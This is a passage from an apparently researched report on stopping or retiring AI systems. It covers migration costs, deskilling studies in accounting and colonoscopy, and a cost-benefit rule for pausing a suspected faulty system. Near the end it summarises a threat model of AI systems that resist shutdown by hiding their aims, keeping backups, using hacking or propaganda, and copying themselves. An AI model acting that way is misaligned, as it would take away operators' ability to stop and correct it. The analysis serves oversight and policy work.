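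When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporated its articles. Such an order would affect many versions at once, perhaps including the shared base models OpenAI uses to build new ones. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit brought by authors and to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but the settlement did not require it to destroy any models.

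Compared with the FTC's cases, an order covering a whole family of leading models would be a much harder test of the claim that capability is easy to recover. The developer would keep its staff, chips and methods, so the weapons precedents suggest that it would face delay and expense more than permanent loss. But it would have to replace a large part of its data, and rivals would keep improving meanwhile.

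### How far the weapons comparison holds

A company can lose some of the data needed to retrain a model even while it prospers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. About 16 percent of the model's training mix came from two collections of books called Books1 and Books2. According to filings in a copyright lawsuit that became public in 2024, OpenAI deleted both in 2022 because it had stopped using them, and the two researchers who had created them had left. If OpenAI also lost GPT-3's weights, it could not train the model again from the original data. The Fogbank plant also closed because nobody expected to need its product again.

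Software can also contain the kind of overlooked detail that caused problems for the engineers who remade Fogbank. While training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's engineers traced several apparently unrelated faults to one rare bug in PyTorch, a free software library that many developers use for training. They had considered such a bug one of the least likely explanations. A model trained before a bug like that was found may owe some of its behaviour to it. If so, a team that followed the documented training process on corrected software would leave out something that shaped the original model.

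The comparison fails most obviously for the weights, which a developer can copy perfectly. The problems of retraining arise only if the developer failed to keep a copy or chose not to.

The comparison with Fogbank also fails because a replacement model is easier to test. The nuclear test ban made a substitute for Fogbank hard to validate, but most buyers of AI can try a new model on their own work within days and keep it if it does better.

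The skills are also less concentrated. A few dozen experienced designers worked in secrecy at two American laboratories, so their knowledge could survive in few other places. The sales on OpenRouter came from 41 developers, and when one of them withdraws a model, competitors' models have usually surpassed it already. One company could therefore lose the ability to train a good model while others still had it.

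All of this depends on the field staying active. If every developer stopped for a generation, the people experienced in training models would retire, and their successors would face something closer to what MacKenzie and Spinardi described. They would have a large advantage over future bomb-makers, because many capable models are already on thousands of private computers and would still answer questions. But they would need chips to run those models, and making advanced chips is itself a craft that depends on experienced people and specialised factories.

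## What do the users of a retired system lose?

Some people felt they had lost a companion when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and they protested. Most customers can usually buy a better model for less money, but they have to move their software to it by a date the developer chose. If the system had taken over people's work, the staff may also find that they can no longer do that work themselves.

### Software that stops working

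Programmers who keep their code on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing software, write a short message to describe each change they save, called a commit. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched these messages for commits that moved a program away from a model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was retiring. Kim found 22,555 such commits from 2024 to 2026 and matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement. In 3,933 cases the model had already shut down, so Kim could check whether the programmer had switched in time.

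A keyword search can match commits that mention an old model for other reasons, so two researchers read a sample of 300 matched commits. They agreed that only 62 percent were real migrations away from the retired model. Most of the rest updated a list or some documentation, or had nothing to do with the retirement. After correcting for these errors, Kim estimated that 82 percent of real migrations came after the shutdown date.

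Only 9 percent of the late changes arrived within a week of the shutdown, and 55 percent within three months. Popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones. Experience didn't help much either. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73 percent of the changes were late both the first time and afterwards.

A late change doesn't always mean that a program broke. In the sample the two researchers read, 40 percent of the real but late migrations repaired something in service, 45 percent were planned changes whose messages mentioned no breakage, and the rest tidied up lists of models. Some of these programs may have been idle, and some programmers may have stopped using the old model in time and removed its name later. If only the repairs count, about a third of all migrations followed a breakdown, and Kim's summary goes too far in describing the whole 82 percent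 as coming after the program had started to fail. But the true share is probably somewhat higher than a third, since programmers don't always mention what went wrong. In the week after Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Haiku, programmers committed fixes at 25 times the rate of the previous eight weeks, which is hard to explain unless many programs had just stopped working.

Usually the failure was obvious because requests to the old model returned an error. But in about 8 percent of real migrations, error-handling code replaced the error with an apology, an empty result or, in one program for identifying dog breeds, the answer "Golden Retriever" every time. These hidden failures are worse than visible ones because users may keep relying on the output for weeks.

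Kim attributes much of the lateness to short notice. OpenAI gave a year's notice before it closed its Assistants API, an interface for building chat assistants, and only 14 percent of the migrations were late. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for the six Claude versions in the comparison, and 79 to 98 percent of the migrations were late. Kim estimates that doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly 60 to 65 percent.

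That estimate probably depends heavily on the Assistants API. When OpenAI gave about six months' notice, between 59 and 97 percent of migrations were still late, and Anthropic's longest notice had the highest late share of all. Customers also had to rewrite code to leave the Assistants API, which was unusual and may have encouraged them to plan ahead. A year's notice may well help, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one case.

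The amount of work depended on what the customer had built.

| How the program used the model | Migrations | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent prompts and used the answers | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Let the model use tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Had the model draw on a store of documents | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Relied on a fine-tuned version | 62 | 14 | 693 |

For most customers, then, moving meant little more than changing a name. Fine-tuned programs needed the most new code because a customer can't transfer the tuning to a different base model. The figure of 693 lines comes from only 62 cases, though. In the smaller set that the two researchers had checked, the three heavier kinds of program needed between 224 and 411 lines. Lines of code are also a poor measure of labour. About 43 percent of the matched commits listed an AI coding assistant as a co-author, so some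 of those lines may have taken the customers very little time.

Counting lines also leaves out what a customer knew about the old model, such as which instructions it tended to ignore and which of its answers needed checking. Few programmers seem to have recorded this knowledge in a reusable form. Only 4.5 percent of the commit messages mentioned a set of tests comparing the replacement with the original, although some programmers may have tested without saying so. A customer who changes the model name without testing may not discover for some time that the new model handles certain requests worse.

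Customers rarely left the company that had retired their model. Among commits that named the replacement, only 8 percent switched to another provider's model. This suggests that most people found the disruption tolerable, or at least less trouble than learning how a different company's models behave.

Kim could find only public code whose authors named the retired model. The method therefore leaves out the worst losses, where an owner abandoned a program because moving it to another model was too much work. It also leaves out changes inside large organisations, such as the Pentagon's removal of Claude.

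### Experiments that nobody can repeat

Researchers may need a particular version of a model, and a better model can't replace it. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a model that wrote computer code. Academics had used Codex in about a hundred papers, and they objected that nobody would be able to check or extend those results. OpenAI then agreed to keep the model available through its researcher access programme.

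The papers would have survived the shutdown, along with any answers from Codex that their authors had saved. But saved answers cover only the prompts that somebody has already run. To check whether a published result depended on the exact wording of the prompts, a critic has to try other wordings on the same model. Someone who invents a better way of prompting also needs the old model, because testing the method on a newer one would mix the effect of the method with the effect of the model.

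Careful researchers name an exact dated version of a model in their code, so that a developer's updates can't change the results unnoticed. This protection ends when the developer stops serving that version. Kim found that a few commercial-style programs had failed for the same reason, in 6 of 118 migrations on which both readers agreed.

The loss of Codex was a policy choice, since OpenAI still had the model and could run it, as it showed when it changed its mind. Researchers can avoid this risk by studying models whose weights they can download, but they learn less about the commercial systems that most people use.

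### The accountants who lost a skill

A programmer can switch software to a new model in minutes, but people who have let a program do part of their job for years may need much longer to resume doing that work themselves.

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues found an example by accident while interviewing staff about automation in accounting at an unnamed Finnish firm of almost 1,000 people. Several accountants mentioned that they were struggling with a task a program used to do for them. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) describes the case. The researchers then did further interviews and gave a fuller account in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023).

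The task was to track how clients' buildings, machines and vehicles lose value over time. Under Finnish rules, the amount a company writes off in its own accounts can differ from the amount in its tax return, and an accountant has to record the difference. If nobody does, the mismatch grows each year and becomes hard to trace. There is little official guidance, so accountants learn the finer points mostly by practice.

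According to the fuller account, the firm bought a specialised program for this work in 2008. It calculated the figures, filled in the tax forms and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The program was extremely reliable, and one accountant with 15 years at the firm recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

As a precaution, the firm made one accountant responsible for following changes in the rules and training the others, and the program had a function that explained its calculations. But the other accountants saw little point in the training or the explanations. One admitted to not paying attention during the training because the software would apply the new rules anyway.

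In 2015 managers retired the program. There was nothing wrong with it, but they wanted to run all the firm's accounting on one general system, which had no special functions for this task. The accountants asked for some, but they couldn't list everything they needed because they didn't know everything the old program had been doing. The managers considered the function that recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax returns a "luxury feature" and left it out.

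The accountant in charge of training disliked the decision and left soon afterwards. Months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets didn't match, and the firm discovered that nobody had been recording the differences. It had to hire consultants from the old program's maker to trace the errors and correct the reports. As with the restart of Fogbank production, the old process had done something essential that its operators didn't know about.

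Some of the accountants had forgotten how to do the work, and others had never learned it. One had joined at about the time the program arrived and had never done the task by hand. The two groups need different retraining, because a person who once had a skill may need only a refresher.

### Why nobody noticed

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a feedback loop adapted from the management writer Peter Senge. People can make a tedious task easier by practising it carefully, which takes a long time, or by giving it to a program, which works immediately. Once the program proves reliable, they stop paying attention to what it does, and their skill fades. Doing the task by hand would then be harder than before, which makes the program even more attractive. Senge compares this to someone who treats tiredness with caffeine and neglects sleep.

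A second loop involves managers. The program saves time and produces good results, so they see no reason to insist on training, and the staff pay even less attention. Neither loop produces a warning while the program works. At this firm, the explanation function may even have made matters worse by leading people to believe they could look things up if they needed to.

On this account, users lose skill faster with a very reliable program than with a mediocre one, because they have to keep checking the mediocre one. People who work with an AI system that makes frequent, visible mistakes may therefore still be able to do without it. The danger is greater when a system works well for years and then starts to misbehave after its users have stopped checking it.

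### How they recovered

The accountants studied the tax rules and the old program's manual. They could still open the retired program offline to look at old client records, and they copied its forms into spreadsheets to work out how it had reached its figures. The firm ran workshops on difficult cases, had staff write manuals, and sent them on outside courses, which were now compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the program's retirement, their skills were clearly improving. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues don't say whether or when everyone became fully competent again.

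Most of the extra work of restarting fell to the staff. One accountant who had done this work as a sideline now spent most of the day on it. Her manager called the decision frustrating but saw one benefit: people once again understood the figures well enough to notice a wrong one. Senior managers refused to bring back full automation because they thought accountants should have the knowledge themselves, though the firm later tried to automate some of the repetitive parts.

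The firm had two advantages that users of a modern AI system might lack. The old program followed fixed rules, so people could work out its method from its output. A large language model has no comparable set of rules to recover, and copying its answers would not necessarily teach anyone to produce them. The program's maker also still existed and knew the subject thoroughly, so the firm could buy the skill it had lost.

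The evidence consists mostly of interviews after the event, and only four of the employees interviewed had lost skill themselves. Nobody tested their skills before, during or after the program's use. They also wanted the program back, which gave them a reason to stress how hard the work was without it. But they had a reason to understate the loss too, because it is embarrassing to admit that you can't do a task you are legally responsible for. The missing entries are better evidence than anyone's recollection, since outsiders noticed them first.

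### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Some measurements come from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps, growths on the lining of the bowel. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. AI tools can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

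Four Polish clinics introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 as part of a trial that used it on some days and not on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) first compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

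The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the tool was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The difference of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

With the AI, the doctors' adenoma detection rate was 25.3 percent, no higher than before it was installed. A hospital that compared only the days with and without AI would conclude that the tool was finding adenomas in about 3 more patients out of every 100, and that switching it off would lose that benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI in the same way.

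There are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused the whole decline. The trial assigned patients at random to days with or without AI, but nobody could randomise whether a patient came before or after the tool arrived. On 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, Poland suspended its screening programme, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies before the tool arrived and 1,382 after, including those on AI days. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no record of how long each examination took.

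The decline was also uneven. The rate fell by 15 points for the five female doctors and by 3 for the 14 male doctors, which could easily be chance. One clinic started with an unusually high rate of almost 40 percent, and some of its 12-point fall may have been a return to normal. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skills after working with AI.

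If the effect is real, three months seems a very short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to recognise a polyp. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who get used to AI become less focused and motivated without it. Attention might recover much faster than a lost skill.

### After the AI has gone

The Polish doctors still had the AI on other days, so the study couldn't measure the effects of permanent withdrawal. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested those directly at three Norwegian clinics. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

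The Norwegian study counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, because its registry records polyp size without needing a laboratory result. Its figures are therefore not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while still using it on other days | After the AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | not studied |
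| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | not studied | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | not studied | 36.3% |

Less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but experienced doctors didn't. After they stopped using AI, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been temporary, lasting only while doctors alternate between working with and without AI.

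This is the more relevant study for anyone thinking of retiring a system, but it is too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28 percent to about 23. Those doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it and had little to lose. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies each in the last phase. They had also gained more than a year of experience since the start, which could have hidden some deskilling.

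A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Doctors' detection rates without AI held steady after AI was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, called it a "reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors might have improved over three years anyway.

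All the doctors in the Polish and Norwegian studies had learned to do colonoscopies before they used the AI, and the Norwegians had each done at least 100. Neither study therefore covers people who learn a job with AI from the beginning, like the accountant who had never calculated the figures by hand. A hospital whose older doctors would cope well without AI now might still have trouble losing it in twenty years, when those doctors have retired.

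### Four weeks without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. Access returned about four weeks later. The block let economists compare Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere in Europe who had kept access.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two business days after the country banned ChatGPT, then recovered.

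A larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), complicated this result. It used daily data on more than 36,000 programmers and divided them by experience. During the ban, less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The novices may have been wasting time on ChatGPT's poor suggestions, and the experts may have known which tasks to delegate to it. Because the effect varied with experience, the early figure of 50 percent shouldn't be taken as the general effect of losing ChatGPT.

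Programmers may have recovered quickly because they went back to working as they had before, or because they found a way around the block and kept using ChatGPT. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky also examined Google searches and the use of Tor, software that can disguise which country a person is in.

ChatGPT was also only four months old. Its users had learned to program without it and had little time to forget how, and few companies could have built much around it. The Italian ban is therefore good evidence that people can quickly give up a tool they have just adopted. The accounting firm had used its program for at least seven years and needed about two years to make clear progress without it. Nobody seems to have measured the effects of withdrawing a tool after a length of use between those two, or of withdrawing one from a whole profession after years of heavy use.

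### AI debris

Frimpong argues that switching off an AI system does not return an organisation to its earlier condition. The system leaves behind "AI debris", which includes lost skill, procedures that still assume the system's output, records that still contain its classifications, public distrust, unsettled responsibility for mistakes, and harm to people the system treated unfairly.

A retired model's errors could plausibly keep affecting its users. Suppose a bank retires a model that wrongly labelled customers as risky but leaves the labels in its database. The bank's staff, or the next model, may go on treating those customers as risky. Restoring an earlier backup of the weights would not help, because the faulty labels would still be in the bank's records.

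There is little evidence for the items on this list. One of Frimpong's two main cases is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed from 2014 and then dropped because it penalised women's applications. Frimpong acknowledges that there is no independent account of how the tool affected Amazon's hiring after it was dropped, so any lasting influence is an inference.

The other, well-documented case is the Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. The algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom fell into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and later that year fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The harm outlasted the algorithm, but it came from the algorithm's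 use, and an earlier shutdown would have reduced it. The case is not evidence that the tax authority lost anything valuable by stopping.

Frimpong cites the 2018 study of the Finnish accountants to support the claim that organisations struggle to regain lost skills. The accountants did struggle, but they also found ways to relearn the work.

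## How should lost knowledge count in a decision to stop a misbehaving system?

The Finnish accounting firm retired a program that was working well. An operator that suspects its AI system of doing harm must instead weigh what it would lose by stopping the system against damage that may already be happening, usually before it knows whether the suspicion is right. Knowledge is only part of what it would lose, and a rough calculation shows how much that part affects the decision.

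### A rule for stopping

Suppose engineers need time to investigate a suspected fault, and the operator can either stop the system meanwhile or leave it running. The choice depends on six quantities:

- p is the chance that the fault is real.
- H is the harm the system does each month if the fault is real.
- b is the benefit the system provides each month.
- T is the number of months the system would be stopped.
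- R is the restart cost.
- q is the chance that the operator will want the system back.

Stopping prevents an expected harm of pHT. It costs bT in lost benefits and, on average, qR to restart. So stopping pays when

p > (bT + qR) / (HT)

The right-hand side is a threshold. It gives how likely the fault must be before stopping is worthwhile.

Suppose a hypothetical system provides $2 million of benefit a month and would do $10 million of harm a month if it were faulty. An investigation would take three months, and there is a 70 percent chance that the operator will want the system back. If the operator would have to rebuild the model for $30 million, the threshold for stopping the system is (6 + 21) / 30, or 0.90. If the operator has kept the weights and can restart the system for $1 million, the threshold is (6 + 0.7) / 30, or about 0.22. With a 50 percent chance that the fault is real, the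 operator should leave the system running in the first case and stop it in the second.

Even if restarting were free, the threshold would only fall to 0.20, because users would still lose the service for three months. An operator that has kept the weights therefore has little reason to hesitate over lost knowledge. The loss of service may still be a good reason to hesitate, though a safe fallback would reduce it.

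A fixed restart cost matters most for short stops. Stopping the same system for three days would prevent at most $1 million of harm, so a restart cost of $1 million would raise the threshold back to 0.90. An operator can justify stopping for a few days on a suspicion only if restarting costs almost nothing.

All of this assumes that the operator counts the whole harm. If half of it falls on other people and the operator ignores that half, the thresholds double to 1.8 and 0.45. A probability can't exceed 1, so the operator facing a $30 million restart would never stop the system, even if certain of the fault.

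### What the rule leaves out

The most important simplification is the fixed value of q. The more likely the fault is to be real, the less likely the operator is to want the system back, so q should fall as p rises. The restart cost should also get less weight because, if the fault is real, an operator that carries on will probably have to stop later and bear that cost anyway. Stopping now adds a restart cost only if the alarm is false, with probability 1 − p. Replacing q with 1 − p changes the threshold to (bT + R) / (HT + R).

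| Restart cost | Harm that the operator counts | Threshold with q fixed at 0.7 | Threshold if only false alarms add a restart cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | All | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| $30 million | Half | 1.8 (never stops) | 0.80 |
| $1 million | All | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| $1 million | Half | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The result that some operators would never stop the system depends on an unrealistic assumption. With that assumption corrected, a high restart cost still makes a large difference, and a low one makes almost none.

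The restart cost also has a ceiling, which is the system's value when it returns. An operator would not pay $30 million to restore a system that will be worth only $10 million by then. It would do without the system or buy something else, and would lose at most $10 million. With q at 0.7, that reduces the threshold from 0.90 to 0.43. The ceiling is often low for AI models because customers move to newer versions quickly.

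The rule also treats the monthly harm and benefit as constant, expresses everything in money, and assumes that the investigation finds the truth and that the off switch works. It leaves out partial measures, such as removing one dangerous function or serving fewer customers. An operator could refine the rule in any of these ways, but it would first have to estimate the quantities already in the rule, including H, which is usually hard to guess.

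### Why loss-making businesses stay open

Economists have studied a similar choice in business. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observed that firms often operate at a loss for long periods, even when the price of their product is well below what it costs to make. Much of this behavior can be rational if closing is expensive to undo and the future is uncertain.

Suppose a factory will lose $3 million over the next three months, after which it has an even chance of winning an order worth $20 million. If it stays open, its expected profit is $7 million. If it closes and must spend $10 million to reopen for the order, its expected profit is $5 million. Staying open is better whenever reopening would cost more than $6 million. Here the owner accepts the $3 million loss to avoid an expected restart cost of $5 million, which is qR in the stopping rule.

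In a model published in 1989, Dixit let the price vary at random and calculated two trigger prices. A working firm should leave the market when the price falls below the lower one, and an idle firm should enter when it rises above the higher one. At prices in between, neither should change what it is doing. Economists call this dependence on what a firm was doing before hysteresis. Dixit found that the gap between the two prices was substantial even when the costs of entering and leaving were small.

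A firm can also suspend work temporarily. Brennan and Schwartz, two finance economists, modelled a mine that its owner could keep open, close temporarily or abandon. A temporarily closed mine costs money to maintain and to reopen. An AI developer can suspend a system unusually cheaply by archiving its weights, since storage costs almost nothing. Suspension is worth less if the asset decays while idle, as Dumas (1989) assumed some investments do in *Perishable Investment and Hysteresis in Capital Formation*. Archived weights do not decay the way a production team's know-how does.

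Real mines show this inertia. Moel and Tufano (1999), in *When are real options exercised?*, followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. A mine that was average in other respects had a 91.5 percent chance of being open if it had been open the year before, and a 16.0 percent chance if it had been closed. Some closed mines may have been abandoned, but the pattern remained when they excluded 46 mines that had produced no gold for at least two years. Open mines were also somewhat more likely to stay open when the gold price was more volatile, as the theory predicts.

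The evidence that restart costs caused the inertia is weaker. Moel and Tufano had no direct measure of reopening costs, so they used the capital invested in each mine and the type of mining technology as proxies. Neither had a clear effect. They suspect that these were poor measures, which is plausible. But they also found that companies considered the profits of their other mines and businesses when deciding whether to close a mine, which the standard theory does not explain.

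Dixit's argument gives operators of AI systems a legitimate reason to hesitate, but only to the extent that their situation resembles a mine owner's. The owner of a mine loses money by keeping it open after the gold price falls, whereas much of the harm from delaying the shutdown of a misbehaving AI system may fall on people who have no say in the decision.

### When keeping options open favours stopping

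A wish to keep options open can also be a reason to stop. In environmental policy, both acting and waiting can be hard to undo, and Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains that these two kinds of irreversibility work in opposite directions. A power company can't recover the money it spends on equipment to clean its smoke, which is a reason to wait for better evidence that the pollution matters. But if the pollution would do permanent damage, waiting would remove the option to prevent it, which is a reason to act early.

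The OECD uses the term quasi-option value for the value of information that people gain by delaying an irreversible step. How this applies to a misbehaving system depends on which step is irreversible. An operator that has kept the weights can reverse a stop within days, but it may be unable to undo the harm from leaving the system on, for example if the system is leaking medical records or helping someone make a weapon.

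Suppose the invented system has ten months of useful life left, worth $20 million, and a 10 percent chance of a fault that would do $100 million of permanent damage within three months. Leaving it on has an expected value of $8 million (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100), assuming a faulty system produces no benefit. Retiring it permanently has a value of zero, so an operator choosing only between these two options would leave it on.

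If a restart costs $1 million, a three-month stop to investigate is better than either of the other options. The operator gives up $6 million of service and spends $1 million on the restart, leaving $13 million if there is no fault. Allowing for the chance of a fault, the expected value is $11.7 million. If a restart cost $30 million, the operator would never restart, and stopping would amount to retirement. The temporary stop is the best choice only if a restart costs less than about $5 million. Preserving knowledge lets the operator stop as a precaution here without giving up the system.

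Pindyck also warns against relying on typical damage when damage may become catastrophic past a tipping point. A fault that usually does $1 million of harm a month, but in any month has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 billion, does about $11 million a month on average. An operator that has watched the fault for a few months may have seen only the $1 million losses, and would then set H far too low in the rule.

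### Which costs belong in the decision

A decision to stop a system should count every loss that stopping it would cause, no matter who bears it. These losses include lost service, the real cost of a restart, the hours customers spend rewriting their software, and the experiments researchers can no longer repeat. A manager who hesitates because of them is not being irrational or selfish.

The operator should count each loss only once. If it includes the cost of rebuilding the model, it shouldn't also include the model's value, because rebuilding would restore it. It also shouldn't count losses that the shutdown doesn't cause, such as an earlier decline in human skills, although the lack of those skills does make the months without the system more expensive.

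Harm to outsiders meets the same test, since stopping would prevent it, but operators have a financial reason to leave it out. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, show that companies adopt a new technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage it does. The same reasoning applies to withdrawing one. In the example, ignoring half the harm has the same effect on the threshold as doubling both the lost benefits and the restart cost. Fines and liability can correct this by making the operator pay for the harm, if courts can trace it to the system and the company can afford to pay.

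### Money already spent

The rule excludes money the operator has already spent on training, but people often count it anyway. This is part of a wider tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action, which psychologists call escalation of commitment.

*The psychology of project termination*, from the Project Management Institute, cites experiments by Arkes and Blumer (1985) as evidence that people favour projects they have already spent more on. In one, participants imagined running a company that had spent $10 million developing a plane that radar couldn't detect. The project was 90 percent complete when a rival began selling a better plane. Of 48 participants, 41 chose to spend the remaining money to finish it. A second group was asked whether to spend $1 million on the same inferior plane with no earlier investment, and 10 of 60 agreed.

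The first group may have responded to how nearly finished the plane was as well as to the money already spent. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviews more than 35 years of research on escalation. Project completion is one of the causes that researchers have studied most, along with sunk costs and people's need to justify their earlier choices. Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment in which a theatre gave randomly chosen season-ticket buyers a discount. Those who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season than those who got the discount, though all held the same tickets.

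Evidence from banks is closer to an AI operator's decision, because a bank that has lent money to a failing company must choose between admitting the loss and lending more. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 Californian banks over nine years. Banks wrote off more problem loans after their senior managers changed, which suggests that the managers who had made the loans were reluctant to give up on them. But a bank might replace its managers because it has already decided to deal with its bad loans.

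India's government-controlled banks provide a better test. *Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending* (2025) uses the fact that 11 of the 27 banks changed chief executives during the global financial crisis because of a fixed retirement age, not because of their lending. At the time, the regulator let banks restructure troubled loans without classifying them as bad. According to *Lending in a crisis*, a summary from the Indian School of Business, established chief executives used this to keep insolvent borrowers going, since a default would have damaged the executives' reputations. New chief executives were more likely to cut such borrowers off.

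Dixit's theory can't easily explain such a difference, because the value of waiting to see whether a borrower recovers doesn't depend on when the chief executive took office. The comparison shows that the same loan can look worth saving or not depending on whose reputation is at risk. It doesn't prove that new executives always judged correctly, since they have a motive to exaggerate a predecessor's mistakes. An AI company could reduce this problem by giving the decision to stop a system to someone who did not approve its release.

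### Overestimates and interested advice

An operator may also overestimate how much knowledge it would lose. In the example, an operator that has kept the weights but wrongly expects a restart to cost $30 million would require a 90 percent chance of a fault before stopping the system, instead of 22 percent. If the real chance is 50 percent, the operator would leave the system running and give up an expected gain of $8.3 million.

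People can easily overestimate restart costs because they tend to imagine restoring exactly the same thing when an equivalent would do. They may also assume that a workforce forgets everything, which RAND's restart studies contradict. But people also underestimate restart costs. NNSA was too confident about Fogbank, and the Finnish managers dismissed the function they most needed as a luxury. An operator therefore can't correct the estimates it receives by simply reducing all of them.

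The engineers who built a system are often best able to estimate what knowledge would be lost by stopping it, because they know which parts are poorly documented. But they may also lose their project. Their warning that the system is irreplaceable is informative only to the extent that they would be less likely to give it if the system were easy to replace. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a system is irreplaceable. If the engineers would make that claim 90 percent of the time when it is true and 60 percent of the time when it is false, hearing it should raise the manager's estimate only to about 27 percent. If they would always make the claim, the estimate should stay at 20 percent.

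It is more useful to ask for facts that someone else can check, such as which files are missing or how long the last restart took. Advisers can also give low estimates because of their own interests, as the S-3 contractor may have done when it proposed a restart.

### Dependence that grows during the delay

Waiting for more evidence can make a later stop more expensive. While the operator investigates, customers build more software around the system, and their staff practice working without it less. If the benefit users would lose in a month without the system rises from $2 million to $5 million over a year, and restarting costs $1 million, the threshold for stopping rises from 0.22 to 0.52, so evidence that would have justified stopping at the start of the year may not be enough by the end.

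The extra harm is real, because users would suffer it. The operator is wrong to treat the delay as harmless. Users may also need the system more than when they adopted it, yet be no better off, only because they have given up their old way of doing the work.

Expanding an AI system slowly preserves the option of halting it later. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a company that learns about a technology's dangers both by expanding its use and by waiting. The company can't scale it back afterwards and may not bear all the harm. They find that a regulator who is unsure what the company knows or wants can get the best guaranteed result by limiting how fast the technology expands and adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. Their assumption that expansion is irreversible is too strong for most AI services, which an operator can shrink, but it becomes more realistic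 as dependence on a service grows.

### Six reasons a system may be hard to unplug

Lost knowledge is only one obstacle to stopping an AI system. Sourbut's *Can't we just unplug it?* describes six properties that can make a system hard to stop. He wrote the essay after officials at Britain's Foreign Office asked whether people could unplug an AI that became too dangerous.

| Property | How it makes stopping harder | Effect on the stopping rule |
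|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react | H may grow sharply before anyone decides |
| Imperceptibility | People don't notice its growing power or harmful aims | The operator's estimate of p is too low |
| Robustness | Backups keep it running when one part fails | The stop may not work |
| Dependence | Other valuable things rely on it | b and R are higher |
| Defence | Weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection deter or defeat attempts to stop it | The stop costs more or fails |
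| Expansionism | It copies itself or grows | Stopping one copy may not be enough |

Knowledge loss is part of the problem of dependence, which Sourbut compares to a company being "too big to fail". A shutdown would damage things people value, including capabilities that nobody can recover. Those people have a reason to resist it, so an operator may not be free to act on its own assessment. Sourbut expects the first serious pressure against unplugging AI systems to come from economic and emotional dependence. The campaign to bring back GPT-4o fits the emotional part of that prediction.

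Sourbut mentions knowledge explicitly only in a note on robustness. Engineers call the number of people who would have to be hit by a bus before a team lost essential knowledge for good the project's "bus factor". Companies raise it by training more people and writing things down. This makes a service harder to disable by accident, but it also makes it easier to choose to stop the service deliberately, because it would be easier to restart.

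Unlike most of the other properties, dependence usually leaves an operator able to stop the system, if the operator is willing to accept the consequences. A system that has copied itself to computers outside the operator's control, for example, may keep running whatever the operator decides, and a better archive would not help.

### What if most alarms are false?

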